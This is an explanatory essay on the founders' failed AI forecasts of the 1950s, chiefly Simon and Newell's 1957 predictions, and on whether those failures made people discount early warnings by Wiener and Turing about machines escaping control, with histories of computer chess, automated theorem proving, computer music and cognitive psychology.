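# Failed early AI forecasts and the credibility of claims about superhuman machines

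## What is the credibility discount, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can understand language, learn, reason and solve problems as people do. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of the field's founders forecast that computers would soon match people at much of this. Some gave dates, which passed without such machines being built. In the same decades, a few scientists warned that machines might one day surpass people in general ability and escape their control, but hardly anyone acted on the warnings.

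Some of the warnings date from the 1950s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a machine able to learn would be under no obligation to decide as people would have decided. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing used a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, to raise the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He raised it again that year in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he expected them to take control at some stage. Yet according to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on the theoretical limits of controlling such machines, these fears belonged mostly to fantasy for decades. The institutes it lists as having since taken them up, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, all date from 2000 or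 later.

One explanation is that people had heard thinking machines were ten years away, saw none arrive, and so assumed that all later claims about machines surpassing people, including warnings, were equally unfounded. This effect is a credibility discount, in which people believe a claim less because earlier claims that sounded like it proved false. The term applies whether or not the lower belief is reasonable.

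The nearest published statement of the idea is in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, where the historian of technology Colin Garvey (2018) writes that by the early 1970s AI had "lost credibility, and with it, the ability to make promises." His claim is about promises, and extending it to warnings takes a further step. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) also traces a misjudgment of AI to its record of grand promises and poor results, but the error he describes is people's false confidence that they understand the subject, rather than disbelief.

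### A small field with few sponsors

John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955). He wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at Harvard, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They proposed that ten men work together for two months in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 despite the doubts of one of its directors, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999),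 the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell came to Dartmouth to report on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from a standard work of symbolic logic. They had devised it with the programmer J. C. Shaw. Simon, a political scientist and economist by training, taught at what is now Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Newell, a mathematician, worked at RAND, a research organization that the US Air Force had set up. As the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the program treated reasoning as a tree in which each branch was a sequence of possible steps. It cut off unpromising branches using rules of thumb, or heuristics, so the method is called heuristic search.

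If ten steps are possible at each point, there are a million different sequences of six steps. A heuristic that keeps only two of the ten leaves 64, but that number doubles with every further step and passes a million again by the twentieth. Heuristics delay this multiplication, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion, but don't end it. They are also fallible and sometimes discard the sequence that contains the answer.

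The Logic Theorist manipulated symbols by explicit rules. This approach, symbolic AI, dominated the field until the 1980s and held back a rival approach that trained networks of simulated neurons. Few people led symbolic AI. McCarthy and Minsky started a laboratory at MIT in the late 1950s. McCarthy left in the early 1960s and founded another at Stanford, and Simon and Newell built a third at Carnegie. All four won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, within its first ten years.

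The Air Force and the Navy paid for much of the early work. From 1962 an office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supplied most of the money, on easy terms. The National Research Council reports that one MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that because AI had produced so little of commercial value, the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. So a handful of men with a reason to sound hopeful spoke for the whole field, and their mistakes could easily be mistaken for those of the field as a whole.

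### Promises, forecasts and warnings

Garvey borrows from linguistics the point that a promise ("we will build this soon") commits the person who makes it to a course of action, so a broken promise counts against that person. A forecast with a date ("a computer will do this by 1967") doesn't commit anyone to act, but it can be checked when the date arrives. Many of the founders' claims had no date, which protected them from this check. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the time, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

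A warning that a machine may be dangerous if someone builds it is conditional, so it does not need a date. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) mentions friends who expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but declines to make any such prediction himself because he is not a chess expert. His argument does not depend on one. He argues that a machine that works faster than its operators can follow may do its damage before they know that they should switch it off. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell.

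The difference between a forecast and a warning can be put as a product of probabilities:

P(harm by year T) = P(machine built by T) × P(harm by T, given that it is built by T)

A missed forecast is evidence about the first factor on the right, but it doesn't bear directly on the second, which is the subject of Wiener's argument. Suppose a listener gave a 50 percent chance to a superhuman machine within twenty years and a 20 percent chance to disaster if it came, or 10 percent overall. If missed forecasts lower the 50 percent to 5, the overall chance falls to 1 percent, and the listener can still find the argument for danger as convincing as before. A listener who stops worrying for this reason has applied a discount, perhaps a sensible one. But concluding that the people giving the warning are cranks lowers the second factor as well, and a missed chess forecast gives no grounds for that.

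Speakers did not keep forecasts and warnings separate. When Simon and Newell forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was not scientific writing. According to Garvey, they replied that they wanted intellectual leaders to pay attention to important developments that were only a decade away. A forecast defended as advance notice is hard to tell from a warning, so a listener who later judged it wrong could easily have come to trust both forecasts and warnings less.

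### The four links

For the founders' missed forecasts to explain the neglect of warnings, four things must have happened:

1. The founders made forecasts, and people outside the laboratories noticed them.
2. The forecasts failed where those people could see it.
3. The same people lowered their trust in the whole subject.
4. The lowered trust reached warnings.

Historians could look for evidence of each of these. If outsiders noticed the forecasts, some should have repeated them before the deadlines. Some should also have believed them, because people can't lose trust they never had. The National Research Council says that the researchers' bold visions grew into excessive claims as they reached the public, so people may have been reacting to stronger claims than the founders had made. It is less certain that people believed those claims. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon, Minsky and their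 most optimistic colleagues did not persuade most people. When McCarthy told Pierce in 1961 that his general picture of computing was almost completely false, Pierce answered that he was not at all converted, so he had little trust to lose when the deadlines passed.

If the failures were visible, critics should have named specific claims and their dates soon after those dates passed. General complaints that AI had not delivered are weaker evidence, because computer sellers had always made futuristic claims. Haigh says AI differed because overoptimistic forecasts in other branches of computing, such as graphics and databases, eventually came true.

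Distrust of the whole subject is harder to establish. A disappointed listener can blame the forecaster, the method, or the very idea of an intelligent machine, and the chain continues only in the last case. Damage to people who had forecast nothing would be a sign of this wider distrust. The AI researcher Drew McDermott feared such damage in 1984. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he imagined failed hopes for AI, including self-driving cars, leading to a backlash in which nobody could get money for "anything connected with AI." McDermott was describing a fear, but Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*, calls artificial intelligence a "tainted brand" to which terms like "expert systems" became alternatives. He also relays a likely mechanism from the historian Jon Agar. Researchers had blurred the line between narrow achievements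 and general intelligence, which led to vast promises but also allowed an attack on one part of the field to damage all of it.

The best evidence of a discount on warnings would be someone who dismissed one and cited the failed forecasts as the reason. Wiener is a good test case because he was not one of the founders whose forecasts failed. If listeners discounted his warnings too, they distrusted the subject and not only the founders. If the discount was real, computer scientists and research officials, who knew the forecasts well, should have discounted warnings more heavily than people who had barely heard of the forecasts.

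Garvey's own history includes a case that fits this link poorly. In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, warned that Japan would use AI to dominate the world economy, and the United States soon responded with, among other things, a billion-dollar military computing program. Officials believed this warning even though AI researchers' promises had supposedly lost credibility. The case does not refute the hypothesis, because the warning was about a rival country that officials already feared for other reasons, not about machines beyond anyone's control. But it weakens the claim that distrust of AI promises spread automatically to every frightening claim about AI.

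### Before and after the misses

The most telling prediction is that, if failed forecasts caused the neglect, people took warnings more seriously before the failures than after them. Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in 1967. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, as a medium-term possibility. People should therefore have begun taking warnings less seriously somewhere around 1967 to 1973. Any indifference to Wiener in 1950 or to Turing in 1951 needs a different cause, since the famous forecasts had not yet been made. So does the attitude Wiener complained of in May 1960, when he wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers, since the deadline was still years away.

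Warnings about jobs fit the predicted pattern better. The prospect that computers and automatic machinery would put people out of work drew President Kennedy's attention, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national committee on it. Garvey says these fears were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises. This order of events fits the pattern, but American unemployment was also below 4 percent in those years, which would have calmed such fears whatever the state of AI. Unemployment is also a much more ordinary worry than losing control of machines.

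A further weakness of the comparison is that there was already hype about computers before 1957. Haigh describes Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949), the first popular book on computers, as heralding machines that would quickly match and eventually outstrip the human brain. Some of Wiener's and Turing's listeners may already have been tired of such talk. Also, if almost nobody heeded the warnings in 1955, a discount could not have reduced attention much in 1970, though it could still have kept attention from growing.

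### Main cause, or one cause among several

The strong version of the hypothesis is that the discount was the main cause of the neglect. On this view, people would have taken the warnings seriously decades sooner if the founders had given no dates or had been right about them. This requires all four links to hold for most of the audience. If each link held for four-fifths of the people the previous one had reached, all four would hold for only about 41 percent of the audience. The strong version also requires competing causes to be small, and two possible causes described at the time don't depend on a forecast having failed. In 1960, Wiener himself blamed a popular belief that machines cannot originate anything and must therefore remain subject to their makers. Shannon, in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, thought a takeover by smarter machines was "a long way in the future" because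 existing machines had low intelligence and programming anything general was difficult.

In the weak version, the discount was one cause among several. This could be true even if interest in the warnings was the same before and after the forecasts failed, because the discount may only have slowed later growth in interest. But the weak version is very easy to confirm, since a single editor or official who dismissed a warning by citing the forecasts of 1957 would be enough. It is therefore not very informative until someone specifies whose belief fell, by how much and for how long. A later revival of concern would not settle the matter either. When machines begin to succeed, the old failures matter less and the danger becomes more probable, and both changes would renew interest in the warnings at the same time.

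## What did Simon and Newell predict in 1957?

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's twelfth national meeting, in Pittsburgh. Operations researchers use mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how much a factory should make and when. The society's journal, *Operations Research*, published the speech early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and Newell explain in it that Simon presented the paper but that its content was joint work.

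Simon told his audience a story from the writings of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, about how Adam Smith's ideas had led to the digital computer (Conversable Economist, *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor*, 2019). Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the same history in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. Smith's division of labor inspired the French engineer Gaspard de Prony to organize a group of workers into a human computer, which gave Babbage the idea of building a mechanical one. The story suited an audience of people who advised managers. It presented the computer as a product of good management, and Simon was about to argue that computers would soon take on managers' work.

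### Four predictions with a date and one without

Simon based his predictions on the programs that already existed and on the speed of research. He gave all four ten years, which put the deadline in November 1967. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the speech, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the predictions in full:

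1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition."
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem."
3. A digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value."
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs."

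The chess prediction is the easiest to check, because it only requires knowing whether a computer holds the title. It makes one exception, for a machine that is strong enough to win but barred by the rules. The predictions about the theorem and the music depend on judgment. Simon said that critics would judge the music but not how many had to agree, and he named nobody to decide whether a theorem was important. The psychology prediction is about what psychologists would write. Its second half is broad enough to include a theory that nobody has run on a computer, provided that it describes thinking in terms of how programs work.

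Simon then made a much larger claim, though he said he did not aim to shock anyone. He said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create." Their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future," the range of problems they could handle would match "the range to which the human mind has been applied."

This is close to a forecast of human-level AI, but as Muehlhauser points out, it has no timeline. He finds Simon's meaning unclear, though alongside the ten-year predictions it sounds to him as if Simon meant a few decades. Someone at the banquet could as easily have taken it to mean ten years. Simon was bolder in his summary, which is quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). He said the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind," and no longer limited the comparison to a range of problems.

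### Why ten years seemed enough

The argument began with a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A problem is well-structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known method that is practical to compute. Simon described three ways a problem can fall short. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, so the problem is not numerical. Someone evaluating a school system or a public relations department has only a vague goal. For most practical problems, Simon said, no computational method is available. He thought that most of an executive's decisions, including the most important ones, were closer to the ill-structured end, so operations research had done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president.

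Simon argued that people solve ill-structured problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Researchers had begun to understand these heuristics and write programs that used them, so he concluded that any large, fast computer could now exhibit intuition, insight and learning. He admitted that these were very strong assertions and warned the audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

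Researchers had described one of them, the Logic Theorist, more completely than the rest. Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. One of the book's theorems says that a statement is false if it implies its own negation:

(p → not-p) → not-p

A proof can start from the axiom (A or A) → A. Substituting not-p for A gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. The book defines "p → q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" can be rewritten as "p → not-p", which produces the theorem. Each step is easy to check, but finding the steps is harder because there are several axioms, a growing stock of earlier theorems and unlimited possible substitutions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that one of the Logic Theorist's heuristics was to compare the current state of the proof with the goal and select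 steps that reduced the difference.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), the program's admirers considered its proof of theorem 2.85 more elegant than Russell and Whitehead's. Newell and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it.

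Simon mentioned several other programs. One, by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell the letters O and A apart by their shapes. Another designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers." The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and Simon believed it used the counterpoint of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. A judge he considered competent had told him the music was aesthetically interesting.

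Each prediction was based on existing work. The music prediction drew on the ILLIAC and the opinion of one unnamed judge. The theorem and psychology predictions both drew on the Logic Theorist. The program had proved theorems that logicians already knew, and Simon's group was using it to predict how people behave when they solve the same problems.

Simon said only that several computers could play rudimentary chess. Dreyfus gives a more detailed account. In 1955 Newell surveyed the difficulties of the game and proposed some mechanisms for dealing with them, but judged these so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In 1956 a program at the Los Alamos laboratory beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board.

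Going from doubt to amateur play in two years probably explains much of Simon's confidence. But going from amateur to champion was much harder because of the combinatorial explosion in chess. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering some 729 million sequences. To play like a champion, a program would need either enormous computing power or much better rules for discarding bad moves, and the games of 1956 and 1957 gave little reason to expect such rules within a decade.

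Muehlhauser quotes a recollection by Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck that early researchers expected the secret of great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellectual behavior. If they were right, a champion chess program would have been most of the way to human-level AI. This belief helps explain how Simon could move, within a few sentences, from four particular tasks to everything people had applied their minds to.

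The Logic Theorist was weak support for that step. Its problems were ill-structured in that they involved symbols instead of numbers, but their goal was always exact, because a proof either reaches the theorem or does not. Solving them gave no evidence about problems with vague goals, such as how to run a good school system. It also did not show that proving the theorems required heuristics. A later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics, as Dreyfus notes, so a systematic method would have worked better.

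Simon and Newell thought computers were close to the predicted achievements. In another 1958 text, written with J. C. Shaw and quoted by Dreyfus, they repeated the predictions about the theorem and the music. They added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power needed. In that passage they left out the chess prediction and no longer required the theorem to be new.

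### Bellman's letter and the reply

The first attack in print came from within the profession. Richard Bellman worked at RAND, as Newell did, and had introduced dynamic programming, which solves a long series of decisions by breaking it into smaller problems. The journal received his letter on March 20, 1958, four months after the banquet. In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised anyone who wanted to become a prophet with honor "in their own time and in their own country" to follow what he called the Principle of Optimism, "Never make negative predictions."

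Bellman seems to have meant that people honor optimistic forecasters whether or not their forecasts come true. If so, he was joking about nearly the opposite of forecasters losing credibility when their forecasts fail.

He also objected to the vocabulary. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote his complaint that it was irresponsible to speak of machines that think, learn and create "without a careful statement as to what is meant by these terms," and report that he regarded this use of mental terms as mysticism.

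Simon and Newell (1958) answered in *Reply*, which the journal printed directly after Bellman's letter. They summarized his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist," and said that they would address the three points in turn. Their summary shifts the emphasis by applying "irresponsible" to the predictions. In the sentence that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Bellman applied the term to the undefined words.

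Simon and Newell wrote that they had not explained "think," "learn" and "create" because they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans." This made their position much harder to defend. If they had used "think" to mean searching among possible proofs with rules of thumb, their claim would have been modest and, in 1957, true. By insisting on the ordinary meaning, they invited readers to measure a program that proved 38 theorems against everything that people do when they think.

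Bellman wrote more than nine years before the deadline, when none of the four predictions could yet have failed. He disbelieved them for other reasons, including their undefined words and what he saw as sensationalism. This makes it harder to blame later distrust on the missed deadline, because some of the people who called AI claims hype after 1967 may have thought so from the start. However, Bellman was only one reader, and an unusually expert one.

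Other experts believed the forecast or went beyond it. Dreyfus cites a Russian researcher in cybernetics, the science of control and communication, who called Simon's ten-year estimate "conservative." Fred Gruenberger of RAND thought a world champion was too low a target and proposed "a program which plays better than any man could."

Wiener was too trusting of claims about chess programs. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon said their chess program was good in the opening, although they had not finished debugging it. According to Dreyfus, this encouraged Wiener to tell a meeting of philosophers in 1959 that machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. A philosopher who heard this and later learned how badly the programs played had some reason to doubt Wiener's judgment of what computers could do.

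## How did the four predictions turn out?

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967 without a computer chess champion. He later admitted that this prediction had failed but maintained that the other three had come true on time. Whether they had depends largely on the meaning of words such as "important" and "most," which he had not defined.

### Chess, from MacHack to Deep Blue

MacHack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, was the strongest chess program of 1967. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt gave it fifty rules of thumb based on his knowledge of the game. That year it became the first computer to play a person in a chess tournament.

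Tournament players earn a rating from their results. A master has about 2,200 points, and a player with 2,500 can hope to become a grandmaster, the highest title. Accounts of MacHack's rating differ. The museum gives 1,400. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, writing for ChessBase, quotes Greenblatt's recollection of 1,523. Monroe Newborn, who helped organize the first tournament for chess computers, puts it at around 1,600 in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess* (Newborn, 2020). All three ratings are typical of a good high school or club player. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent should score fewer than two points in a hundred games, so MacHack had almost no chance against an ordinary master, let alone the world champion.

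Hans Berliner, the world champion of chess by mail from 1965 to 1968, laughed at Simon's forecast. In a recollection reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner says he had read about Simon and Newell's own chess program and saw nothing in it that resembled master play.

Programs improved steadily after 1967. Newborn recalls that top players still treated them as laughingstocks in 1970, when six programs met in New York for the first tournament. The winner, written by students at Northwestern University, dominated the field for a decade. Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, earned a master's rating in 1983, as Tony Marsland recounts in a short history in the collection introduced by Thompson (1990). Marsland reports that panelists at a 1984 conference still disagreed about when a computer would be the best player in the world, with answers ranging from five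 years to never.

Even beating a chess player far weaker than the world champion took more than twice as long as John McCarthy predicted. In 1968 McCarthy told David Levy, the Scottish champion, that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet £500 against it and won, according to *Computer Chess* in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. He finally lost in December 1989, when a machine called Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match.

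The *Dr. Dobb's* article, written a few years before a computer beat the world chess champion, estimated that chess computers were improving by about 40 rating points a year. Its author calculated that at this rate they would match the best human players in 1997. He then moved the date up to 1994 because he expected new parallel hardware to speed up progress.

The straight-line prediction was right. IBM had hired part of the Deep Thought team to build a successor, Deep Blue. It lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4 to 2 in February 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, according to its designers' paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001).

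Some people disputed that this fulfilled the prediction. In a mailing-list discussion that October, Sullivan (1997, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*) pointed out that no major chess organization had recognized the match as a title contest. Crocker (1997, *Re*) replied that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship, because its designers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. Simon's prediction does require a title if read literally. But Schaeffer puts the best programs today at almost 4,000 rating points, over a thousand more than any human player, so the objection changes the date of fulfillment by a few years at most.

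### Why ten years was too short

A chess player usually has 30 to 40 legal moves to choose from. Taking 35 as typical, and counting each player's move separately, the number of different lines n moves deep is about 35ⁿ:

| Moves ahead | Possible lines |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1.5 million |
| 6 | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion |

Simon and Newell had reason to expect numbers like these. Shannon (1950) had estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a typical game allows 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

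The 1957 forecast therefore depended on heuristics that could discard nearly all lines of play, much as people do. Simon told Stewart (1994) in an interview that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. Researchers did not soon find heuristics this good for chess, as the forecast required. Berliner came to think that nobody could have written them by hand, because the knowledge involved was too complex for a programmer to keep adjusting. Cruder rules sometimes discarded the best move. According to Marsland, a leading program called Cray Blitz used such rules at first, but the time saved was often not worth the risk, and its programmers dropped the method once they had a faster computer.

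Alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers including Simon and Newell invented independently, was a safer way to skip lines. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game even. It then considers a different move and sees that the opponent has a reply that wins its queen. It can reject that move without examining the other replies, because the move is already worse than the first. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it only has to examine roughly the square root of the total number of lines, so it can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of work.

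But the number of lines of play still multiplies with every level of search. Newborn says that each extra level takes about four times as long in practice, so a computer 1,000 times faster searches only five levels further. If computing power doubles every two years, computers become 32 times faster in a decade, enough to search two or three more levels. Faster machines alone could not have turned the amateur play of 1957 into championship play by 1967.

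Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov, or about 23 billion in three minutes. Pruning let it cover every line to an average depth of about 12 moves, where the same number of positions would otherwise have covered fewer than seven. It also followed some promising lines much further. A computer that examined 1,000 positions a second, a generous figure for 1957, would have needed about 260 days to examine as many. Getting from 1,000 to 126 million takes 17 doublings, or 34 years at one doubling every two years. By this rough calculation, a machine relying on search was unlikely to win much before the 1990s.

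Simon gave more of the credit to knowledge. In one of the two commentaries in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its 1996 defeat, which was worth a fraction of a level, so most of its improvement must have come from better chess knowledge. The account by its designers, Campbell and his colleagues, supports this. They say they spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the part of the machine that judges positions, which used over 8,000 features of the board.

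That explains why Deep Blue played better in 1997 than in 1996, but not how it came close to Kasparov in the first place. Deep Blue searched billions of positions where a grandmaster considers a hundred, so it did not choose moves as a grandmaster does. Simon seems to have felt this too. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (Gobet, 2001), his former collaborator Fernand Gobet says that Simon was pleased by the result but disappointed that brute force, rather than heuristic search, had produced it.

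### Why winning at chess did not bring general intelligence

In 1950 Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to progress on more important problems, including translation and logical deduction. The methods that won at chess were little use for those problems because they were so specific to the game. Deep Blue's chips generated moves using a grid of circuits laid out like a chessboard, and its 8,000 features were things like pawn structure and king safety.

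The search method was more general, but it needs a complete list of the legal moves, an exact account of what each one does and a clear test of who has won. In Simon's example of an ill-structured problem, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has none of these. Nobody can list all the possible policies or fully predict how employees will respond. Even another board game could be too hard for the method. McCarthy, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki, said the ideas that worked for chess were inadequate for Go, which has far more possible positions.

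The *Dr. Dobb's* article predicted that a computer victory would mean "not much" for the rest of AI, because brute force would not carry over to fields such as robotics. Simon and Munakata agreed that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings. Later programs learned more flexibly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point to AlphaZero, which Google built in 2017. Given only the rules, it taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing millions of games against itself. But it still needed fixed rules and a definite winner.

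Simon's chess prediction was a poor test of his larger claim that computers would soon handle the whole range of problems people do. Even if a machine like Deep Blue had won in 1967, the win would have been little evidence that computers could handle other kinds of problems.

### An important new theorem

The theorem prediction has three serious candidates, and the choice between them depends on what it means for a computer to "discover" a theorem.

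In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. The theorem was important, since mathematicians had wanted a proof for over a century. But Appel and Haken devised the argument, which reduced the problem to a long list of cases. The computer was essential for checking those cases, but it didn't discover anything. Sullivan counts this proof among those that needed human thought as well as computers.

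In 1996 a program called EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof by itself. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and," "or" and "not," and in the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three short equations are enough to define it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. The third is:

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not-y)) = x

It is easy to check that this equation holds in Boolean algebra. The hard part was proving that every system obeying all three equations must be Boolean. Good mathematicians had tried for sixty years before EQP proved it.

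Sullivan thought EQP's proof was the closest match by 1997, but objected that the program had not discovered the theorem, since Robbins had posed the question. Simon used "discover" more loosely. In the extracts printed in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he says that the Logic Theorist could "discover proofs" of theorems that were already in a book. EQP made a discovery by that standard. Its result fits the prediction less well on importance, because the Robbins problem was a narrow question about axioms.

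The AI proofs of 2026 are much harder to dispute. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Because Erdős had guessed the wrong answer, the model had to find the right one as well as prove it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

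The Robbins proof therefore arguably meets the prediction if we accept Simon's loose use of "discover" and a modest standard of importance. The unit distance result of May 2026 is the first of the three candidates that clearly meets it, unless we require the computer to think of the question too.

### Music that critics accept

Simon told Stewart that he had tested the music prediction himself. He played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the later *Computer Cantata*, both composed with computers at the University of Illinois, to several professional musicians without telling them what the pieces were. They found the music aesthetically interesting. Stewart suggested that this was rather subjective, but Simon disagreed.

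Playing the music blind was sensible because it kept listeners from marking the pieces down for being written by a computer, but the test was still weak. Simon chose the listeners, who were musicians rather than critics. He also lowered the standard from "considerable aesthetic value" in 1957 to music "of aesthetic interest" in 1994.

The ILLIAC's music also predates the prediction, and Simon cited one judge's good opinion of it in the 1957 speech. If that was enough, the prediction had already come true when he made it. The natural reading is that he meant something better, in which case the same verdict on the same computer's music could not show that the prediction had come true.

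Later remarks suggest that no consensus formed for decades. Marsland wrote in 1990 that computers would one day make major contributions to music, and that some people would argue they already had. In 1997 Sullivan could not think of anything that even partly fulfilled the prediction and asked whether anyone else on the mailing list could. Simon was right that the prediction did not require a computer to equal Mozart. But he never named a critic who had accepted the music by 1967, so his claim of success rests on his own informal test.

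### Psychology in the form of programs

A program can serve as a psychological theory if it solves a problem using the same steps a person would. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) said that such a theory should predict how well someone will do at a task and explain which mental processes they use. A researcher can compare the program's steps with what people say when they think aloud.

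Simon admitted to Stewart that one could "quibble about the word most," but he counted this prediction as fulfilled because the General Problem Solver, his and Newell's successor to the Logic Theorist, was widely accepted, as were a number of other programs. The objection to "most" is a substantial one, because psychology also studies personality, child development and mental illness, and a number of accepted programs can still fall far short of most of its theories.

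The evidence from the 1960s is also against him. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked at the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where Simon's ideas should have had a friendly reception. They found few papers on computer simulation, and the center ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. One reason was that computers were exasperating to use. The center's machine ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department, he recalled, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers" and stayed as close as they dared to behaviorism, which studied behavior without reference to mental processes.

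Psychologists accepted the idea of thinking as computation after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Life of the Mind* credits Simon with a major role in the rise of cognitive science. His prediction included "qualitative statements" about programs, and a generous reader could count much of this later work as such statements. But the work came at least a decade late, and psychologists could accept that the mind works like a computer without writing their theories as programs. According to Gobet, Simon was disappointed in his last years to see his kind of psychology lose ground, first to networks of simulated neurons and then to brain science.

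### Simon's defense

In September 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon gave the reference and called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology." He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn.

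The dates do not support "highly successful." All four predictions were meant to come true "within ten years," and none clearly had by then. Simon told Stewart that he had been wrong about chess only "by a factor of four," since it would take 40 years instead of 10. That figure was accurate, but it is a large error for a forecast whose main content was its date. Few people in 1957 would have been startled to hear that a computer might win at chess by 1997.

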